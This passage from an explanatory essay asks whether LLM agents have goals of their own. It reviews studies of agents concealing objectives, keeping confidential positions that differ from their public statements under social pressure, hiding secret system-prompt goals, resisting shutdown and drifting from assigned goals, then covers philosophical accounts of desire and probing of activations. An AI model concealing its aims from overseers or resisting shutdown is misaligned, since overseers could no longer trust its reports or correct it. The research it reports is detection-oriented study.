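
Fauchard and colleagues also compared the agents' private reasoning before speaking with what they then told the group. When the texts were mapped by similarity, the private reasoning grouped largely by objective, but the public statements overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that the changes in strategy were largely invisible in public. This is somewhat overstated, because the Seer's silence about its role was public, and overall similarity of wording can hide a drop in one kind of disclosure. Still, an observer would learn more from choices with consequences, such as votes and protection, than from general talk. When the researchers prompted the other players to look for an agent with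 a different objective, the players mostly failed to identify it.

### Principles that models profess

Sometimes the stated objective comes from the model itself. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions about principles, each in ten wordings, and then set them concrete choices that turned on the same principles. They measured the difference as:

deviation = | share of concrete choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it |

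The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten wordings might therefore follow it in only about half of the concrete cases. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on most of the general questions.

Some of these deviations do not show inconsistency. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chose to steer a car into one person to spare five, but not to swerve when that would hit two people. That counts as a deviation, but someone who accepts one death to save five need not accept two. Another general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, which concerns what people do rather than what the model favours.

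The dating example is more useful as a test of explanations, because it shows that a model's stated reasons can omit the feature that changed its choice. GPT-4.1 chose a very attractive partner over a better-paid one when playing Peter, but chose the better-paid partner when playing Kate, although only the characters' names and genders had changed. When the researchers asked for its reasons, it cited compatibility and financial stability and didn't mention gender.

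Gu and colleagues also use a second statistic, Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how far the two sets of answers differ. They read its higher value for GPT-4.1 as a sign of deeper change in the model's internal reasoning. That doesn't follow, because both statistics use only the model's answers.

The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models and found that the two matched much better when models could stay neutral on the general questions. When models could also abstain from the concrete choices, they did so often enough that the correlation fell to about zero or below. Some of the preferences that seem to be revealed by forced choices may therefore result from requiring the model to choose.

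Mahajan and colleagues also put models' stated preferences into the system prompt, but this did not reliably bring the models' choices on a set of AI risk dilemmas closer to those preferences. Writing down a principle that a model already endorses is apparently not enough to make the model follow it.

### Objectives that nobody wrote down

An agent's answers can also follow a criterion that nobody gave it as a goal. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents debated whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. The prompts gave each agent a role but no instruction to agree, persuade or win. In each of five rounds, each agent gave a public answer and a confidential one, which the software never showed to its partner. In some runs, extra background gave one agent something to lose by disagreeing openly,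 or something to gain by agreeing.

The agent's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8% of cases without that background and 39.9% with it. When extra background supported the agent's own position, they differed in only 0.5%, so more text alone doesn't explain the rise. Results for the ten models ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the promotion case, one agent wrote in confidence that it had "publicly aligned with the committee", partly to honour its sponsor's influence. It added that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call this *latent objective emergence*, meaning that a social consideration nobody set as an objective becomes part of how the agent explains its decision. They do not claim that the confidential answer reveals what the model believes.

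That caution is right, because the prompts described pressure to please people even though they didn't make it an objective. A model portraying a colleague with something to lose would naturally write a guarded public statement and a frank private one. The study is therefore good evidence that background text can give a model a criterion to act on, but not that the model tries to please people in general. If a help-desk manager mentions in an agent's goal file that the sales director decides the agent's budget, that might change what the agent reports to the director, even though the manager has added no new goal.

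### Asking the agent

Asking an agent what it is pursuing is easy but unreliable. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make the answers more honest by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues about school-level facts. In half of them the model gives a wrong answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. None of the dialogues involves a hidden objective.

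The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with an ordinary objective and a secret one. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. The system prompt contained the secret objective and an instruction to keep it confidential.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret objective under questioning. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it made a false confession in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives found with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Li and colleagues split each secret objective into three details. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of these details, depending on the task, and the original revealed none. The fine-tuned model still performed well on three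 of the four tasks when the researchers gave it a harmless false objective to confess to instead.

This is an impressive result for so little training, but the secret objective was in the context, so the model only had to repeat it. The confessions described what the prompt required, whether or not the model had managed to do it. In a variant, the fine-tuned model answered questions about runs by the original GPT-4.1. It detected secret objectives almost as well, though it recovered fewer details. Since these weren't its own runs, it can't have been reporting on its own pursuit of an objective.

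The method therefore detects secret instructions, which would help an investigator who can't see the system prompt, but it does not identify a revealed objective. Li and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to objectives that come from training, and that a model might pursue such an objective without being able to put it into words.

Greater honesty may not be the only reason for the confessions. After fine-tuning, the model followed the system prompt over a conflicting user message 61% of the time, down from 72%, so it may have been less likely to obey the instruction to keep the secret. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but was not the main cause. The training did not significantly change how often the model carried out its secret objectives.

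An agent's report can still suggest goals to test. If the help-desk agent says it rang a customer to improve the dashboard figures, the manager can set up a case in which a call would make them worse and see whether the agent still calls.

### Telling the explanations apart

That call might have been a random slip, a misreading of the ban, part of a role, or a step towards some other objective.

Random slips vary between runs of the same situation. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates an AI system's consistent errors from its inconsistent ones:

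error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of an agent's error, and variance is the scatter. If a forbidden call scores 1 and no call scores 0, an agent that calls in 90 of 100 runs has an average squared error of 0.9, of which 0.81 is bias² and 0.09 is variance. For an agent that calls in 10 of 100 runs, the error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so its calls look like noise. But this reading requires the runs to be alike. An agent that always calls when no staff are free, and only then, might also call in 10% of a mixed batch of tickets, although it is following a strict rule. Running the same ticket many times would expose the rule.

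Some noise arises only when the software picks the model's next word, usually with some randomness. Shkolnikov asked Gemma and Qwen questions about an equipment log and found that the usual settings left a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, and false answers occurred even where the model gave the true answer a higher probability. With open-weight models, researchers can avoid this noise by reading the probabilities directly.

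Clearer wording is a better test for a misreading than repetition, because an agent can misread a sentence the same way every time. Clearer wording ended the resistance to shutdown that Google DeepMind examined in Gemini. The ideal clarification adds information but not emphasis. If an agent phones customers despite a ban on contacting them, for example, the ban could add that "a phone call counts as contact, even if the customer asks for one". If the calls then stop, the agent had probably misread the ban. But wording may not explain everything. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt.

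If the wording has cued a role, the behaviour should depend more on how the prompt describes the agent than on what its actions achieve. For example, calling the help-desk agent a "customer champion" might lead to calls that a plain description would not. The manager could test this by changing the description while keeping the goal and tickets the same, and then by making calls lengthen the wait. If the calls stop when the title is removed but continue when they lengthen the wait, that is good evidence of a role. Partial results, like the traders' smaller but still positive effect, suggest a mixture.

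An agent pursuing another objective should show nearly the opposite pattern. It should keep pursuing that objective when the wording and title change, and it should act differently when circumstances change. If the manager suspects that the agent is pursuing a low figure on the dashboard rather than shorter waits, she could stop the dashboard from counting calls as replies. An agent pursuing the figure should then make fewer calls and find another way to lower it, such as sending automatic acknowledgements. An agent that called customers out of habit would do neither.

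She would still need to find out where that objective came from. It might be in another document, such as a service agreement that sets a target for the dashboard, and she could test this by removing the document. If the behaviour continues after she has removed every such document, the objective is probably in the model's weights, and editing the goal file might suppress it but would not remove it.

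## Is the goal the agent's own, or only a description of its behaviour?

Even when an agent pursues its written goal consistently as the wording and circumstances change, people can disagree about whether it wants anything. Some philosophers would say it wants what its file describes. Others would say that the model is playing a character who wants it, or that describing the software as wanting something is only a useful way to predict what it will do.

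These views are easiest to compare on a simple case. Suppose an agent's goal file reads "Hold a Valentine's party at the café on 14 February, from five to seven". Isabella had much the same goal in Smallville, but this agent can send real email and spend real money. It invites forty people, orders a cake, and moves the party to the library when the café floods.

The goal of holding the party might belong to the *model*, the *persona* or the *whole system*. The model's weights may be running thousands of other agents at the same time. The persona is the character in whose voice the model writes. The whole system includes the harness and the files.

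### A pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. His test is whether the system is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). The party agent passes because someone who knows about the party can predict that the agent will look for another room after the flood, while someone who has only read the agent's earlier emails would find this much harder.

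On this view, the goal belongs to the whole system rather than to the model alone. The same weights may also be in use to plan a funeral for another customer, and no single set of desires would predict the behaviour in both cases. The prediction about the library would also fail in a fresh session without the file, even though the weights haven't changed.

The test may be too generous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *AI Wellbeing* that, on some versions of the view, a thermometer might count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or a designed one. It doesn't for a thermometer, and it wouldn't for a script that mails the same invitation to forty addresses. But nobody can predict the move to the library by reading the model's weights, so attributing the goal to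 the party agent is useful.

List expects many people to object that this still leaves agency largely in the eye of the beholder. He would ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent. His account of free will also requires an agent's beliefs and desires to be the "difference-making causes" of its actions. This resembles the definition of governing, under which changing a stored goal has to change behaviour, but List's condition applies to a state of the agent rather than a sentence in a file. Swapping the stored goal can show that the sentence affects behaviour without showing that the agent has adopted the goal.

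### Dispositions and sentences

*Dispositionalists* look at what a system would do across a range of circumstances. Robert Stalnaker defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He likewise defines belief in terms of desire, so an observer has to attribute the two together.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this definition to Isabella. They argue that the best candidate for her desire is the sentence in her memory about the party, because it led to complex behaviour that tended to bring a party about. They describe her as meeting every resident and asking for suggestions. Park and colleagues reported only that she invited friends and customers, but even this smaller effort supports the argument.

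But when the stored sentence and the disposition differ, the desire is the disposition by Stalnaker's definition. In the share-trading experiments, Qwen3-235B kept seeking profit after the researchers had changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. By his definition it still wanted profit, so on this theory a sentence in a file can cause a desire but can't be the desire. The theory also allows a goal to belong to either the model or the whole system. The disposition to hold parties belongs to the whole system if it depends on the file, and to the model if it would survive the loss of the file and the history.

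*Representationalists* hold that an agent has a goal only if an internal state with a particular content helps to cause its behaviour. Jerry Fodor set three conditions for such states: their content can be evaluated, for example as true or false; they have causal powers; and everyday generalisations about belief and desire are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that someone who wants to hold a party and learns that the venue has flooded will usually look for another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Smallville's agents clearly meet these conditions, and that their language of thought is English.

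This argument needs more evidence for the third condition, because models and goals differed so much in the experiments on drift and conflicting instructions. If an agent reads a ban and ignores it, the ban still has a meaning, but it doesn't function as a desire.

Some philosophers would reject even the first condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, the sentence a person typed into the goal file still means something, but the agent's own note to "ask the bakery about a cake" doesn't. Most of the agent's memory would then fail Fodor's test, though the bakery would still receive the order. A possible reply is that even a model's new text can inherit its meaning from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024)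 defend this idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, but they also argue that it faces a separate challenge over how such text could refer to new things.

For a representationalist who accepts the stored sentence as a representation of the goal, the goal again belongs to the whole system, since the file is outside the model. A representationalist who wants to place the goal in the model has to look for it in the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein defend part of this approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They survey theories on which a state represents something by carrying information about it, having the right causal link to it, sharing its structure, or having the function of tracking it, and they argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

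A minority of philosophers also require consciousness for belief or desire. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief consists partly of dispositions to have experiences, so if the party agent has no experiences, it is at best a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, the agent wants the party only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when the party seems to be happening. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that people could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires and still be unsure whether the aliens were conscious.

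### A character's goal

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) attribute the goal to a character the model plays. Given a description of someone planning a party, a model trained to continue human writing produces what such a person would probably write. The character appears to want a party, but in their view the underlying model has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

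On this account, the model never settles on a single character. It keeps open every character that fits the text so far, and each new message rules some out. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which, as in Shkolnikov's guessing game, the model hasn't secretly chosen an object. They mention that this is easy to fix by having the model write the object down where the player can't see it. A goal file does something similar for the party by fixing the aim at every step, but it doesn't fix what sort of host the agent is, so a series of gloomy emails could still turn a cheerful host into one who cancels. The trader in the payoff-reversal test may likewise have been playing a stock character.

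Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between an agent acting for itself and one playing a character that acts for itself "starts to look a little moot" once the agent can send email. The party agent's guests receive real invitations even if nothing in the system wants them to come. The paper also focuses on models before fine-tuning. Developers have since trained models heavily on long tasks, so the claim that the underlying model has no goals needs new support.

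Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, develop the idea for trained models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. For instance, a model trained to put security holes in code may express a wish to harm people, as though it had inferred that the Assistant is malicious. The model doesn't change in this broad way if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it then suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions.

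Here the persona has the goal, although the party agent may involve two personas. The Assistant has traits it gained in training, and it has taken on the party as a job. If the file also gives the agent a name and a backstory, the Assistant may be playing a host. The Assistant's traits should then limit how it pursues the goal. For example, it might refuse to threaten guests who decline, even if the file included an instruction to do so.

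Some goals that a model states seem to come from fiction. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training encouraged this goal. An agent's statement that it has a hidden goal may therefore be better evidence of the stories it was trained on than of what it will do.

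Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the persona explains. The *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, is one extreme: the model has alien aims and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. At the other extreme, the model resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. In between, training might create a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. If it always chose whichever persona kept users talking, the system would pursue users' attention even though no single persona had that goal.

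One of their experiments tested whether a post-trained model's preferences affect text outside the Assistant's replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message in the user's voice. The message assigned a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a plan to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails, and it stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it gave higher odds to the result that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two results about equal odds.

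The coin result fits a model with preferences of its own, but it also fits an Assistant whose character influences other text the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats as plain text, with no chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, which counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. Marks and colleagues generally see few signs that trained models pursue coherent goals outside conversations. They don't think these observations settle the matter, and they expect that much larger amounts of later training could produce aims that belong to no persona.

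### When both belief and goal are unknown

On any of these views, an observer still has to work out what the agent wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this is hard with language models. Following Dennett, they treat action, belief and desire as a triad in which knowing any two often lets an observer predict the third. With an animal, the observer can usually assume that it wants food, safety or a mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so the observer must infer both beliefs and desires from actions alone, and many combinations fit the same actions.

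Suppose the party agent never books the café. It may not care about the party, or it may care but believe someone else has booked the café. It may also think the task is an exercise and the café isn't real. The goal file doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it records only what the agent is supposed to want.

Models' beliefs also depend more on context than those of people or animals do. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In more theatrical scenarios, including one about a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini when told to stop role-playing. They conclude that some prompts change what a model believes, while others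 only get it to play a role. The party agent's file could do either, and we can't tell which from its wording alone.

As with the mouse and its cheese, some finer questions may also stay open, such as whether the party agent wants this particular party or any pleasant gathering of these forty people. Smith and colleagues suggest that such questions may have no correct answer, but this does little harm as long as the possible descriptions predict the same actions.

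The larger problem is easier to reduce for agents than for chatbots. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we can't tell which statement it believes, if either. But if an agent tells guests the café is ready while asking the library for a room, the request is evidence that it doesn't believe the café is ready. Smith and colleagues agree that agents may provide clearer evidence, but warn that realistic settings also bring more rival explanations.

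An experimenter can also combine a goal swap with a change in the facts. The file might ask for either a party or a quiet evening, and the café might be either open or flooded, which makes four versions of the task. A proposed combination of goal and belief then has to explain the agent's behaviour in all four. If the agent seeks another room only when it has the party goal and has read about the flood, it is hard to maintain that it doesn't care about the party. Some of the odd combinations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe would still fit the agent's behaviour.

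Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) also consider the problem empirical, although their results in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* were discouraging. They tested two methods of reading a model's beliefs from its activations, and both failed to generalise in very basic ways. In the journal version, they argue that recent arguments against the very possibility of beliefs in language models are misguided.

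Such research needs a standard for what counts as a belief inside a model, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, partly because many internal structures are likely to be roughly coherent. Uniformity means the model represents its beliefs the same way across subjects, so a method developed on one subject would also work on others. Use is the hardest criterion to establish by reading activations, as a study of navigation illustrates.

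### Looking for a goal inside a model

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid towards a goal square. At each step the model received the complete map as text and chose to go up, down, left or right. The maps ranged in size from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and in layout from open floors to mazes. Because the model could see the whole map, the researchers could compute the best moves exactly, without guessing what was hidden from it.

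The agent's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest maps and 79% on the largest. Walls made a bigger difference, with 100% of moves optimal on open floors and 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a map, or swapping the start and the goal, had no significant effect. This suggests the agent responded to the layout and had no strong preference for a direction.

The agent was less consistent when a map contained something that merely looked like a goal. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs, while an agent indifferent to keys would have done so about half the time. It reached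 the goal in 71% of these runs and 76% of those without the key, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. A dispositionalist could say that the agent had a weak desire for keys, while a representationalist who looked only at the stored text would find no such desire. On the role-play view, the model was playing someone who plays video games.

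The researchers next trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. Each probe took a pair of coordinates and predicted what was on that square. The better of two probes was correct about 70% of the time. Its top prediction for the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest maps, but it recovered the walls poorly. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the recovered map fell from 75% to 60%.

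At the same time, information about the next move became easier to recover. A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so in 0.1%, but that is a low standard because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares.

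Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the agent's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 58% were right on the map the probe had recovered. They infer that a substantial share of the failures came from an imprecise map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but some of the matches must be luck, since in open areas two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real map better (87%) than the recovered one (82.5%).

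None of these results shows that the model *used* the information at the places where the probes found it. To test this, the researchers took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was on a different square and inserted them into the current run. If the model relied on the activations they replaced, its choice of move should have changed. Replacing one layer's activations at the end-of-prompt tokens, where the map probes had found their information, had no effect. The choice changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the map's tokens or at the token just before the move.

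The model may therefore have taken the goal's position directly from the map. In that case, the copy at the end of the prompt would still show where the goal was, but changing it would not affect the model's choice. Alternatively, the model may have used many copies, so that changing one was not enough. The researchers describe these tests as preliminary and leave both explanations open.

A model can also know where the goal square is without aiming for it, since it would have to represent the same square to describe someone else's game. Finding the café and the time of the party in the party agent's activations would therefore show only that the agent had registered the arrangements.

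### Which disagreements change predictions?

Several of these disputes would lead people to expect different behaviour from the party agent:

| Disagreement | Possible test | What each side expects |
|---|---|---|
| Does training shape a whole character or separate habits? | Train the model to inflate catering bills | If a character, it also lies to guests. If separate habits, only the bills change |
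| Does the agent believe the party is real or treat it as fiction? | Tell it to stop role-playing | If it believes, it continues planning. If it is performing, it drops the party |
| Does the model have aims that no persona has? | Change the persona many times and look for a common direction | If so, different hosts depart from their files towards the same end. If not, departures vary with the host |
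| Does the model use a representation that a probe has found? | Alter the represented venue in the activations | If so, invitations name the new venue. If not, they stay the same |

The tests are imperfect. An agent might keep planning in the second test because it ranks its file above the new message, and departures in a common direction might come from a habit that all the personas share. But people who disagree on these points can at least say in advance which results would count against their views.

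Other disputes make no difference to how anyone should expect the agent to behave. An interpretationist and a dispositionalist who leaves out conscious experience can agree on what the party agent would do in every circumstance and still define "desire" differently. Whether the persona or the whole system wants the party also makes no difference, provided both sides agree about what happens when the operator edits the file, changes the persona or replaces the model. In either case, the operator can use whichever description is convenient.

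Whether the agent is conscious may also make no difference to the party, but the question is still substantive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Isabella's desires because, on some theories, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. If such a theory is true and the party agent has real desires, cancelling the party could be bad for the agent as well as for the guests.
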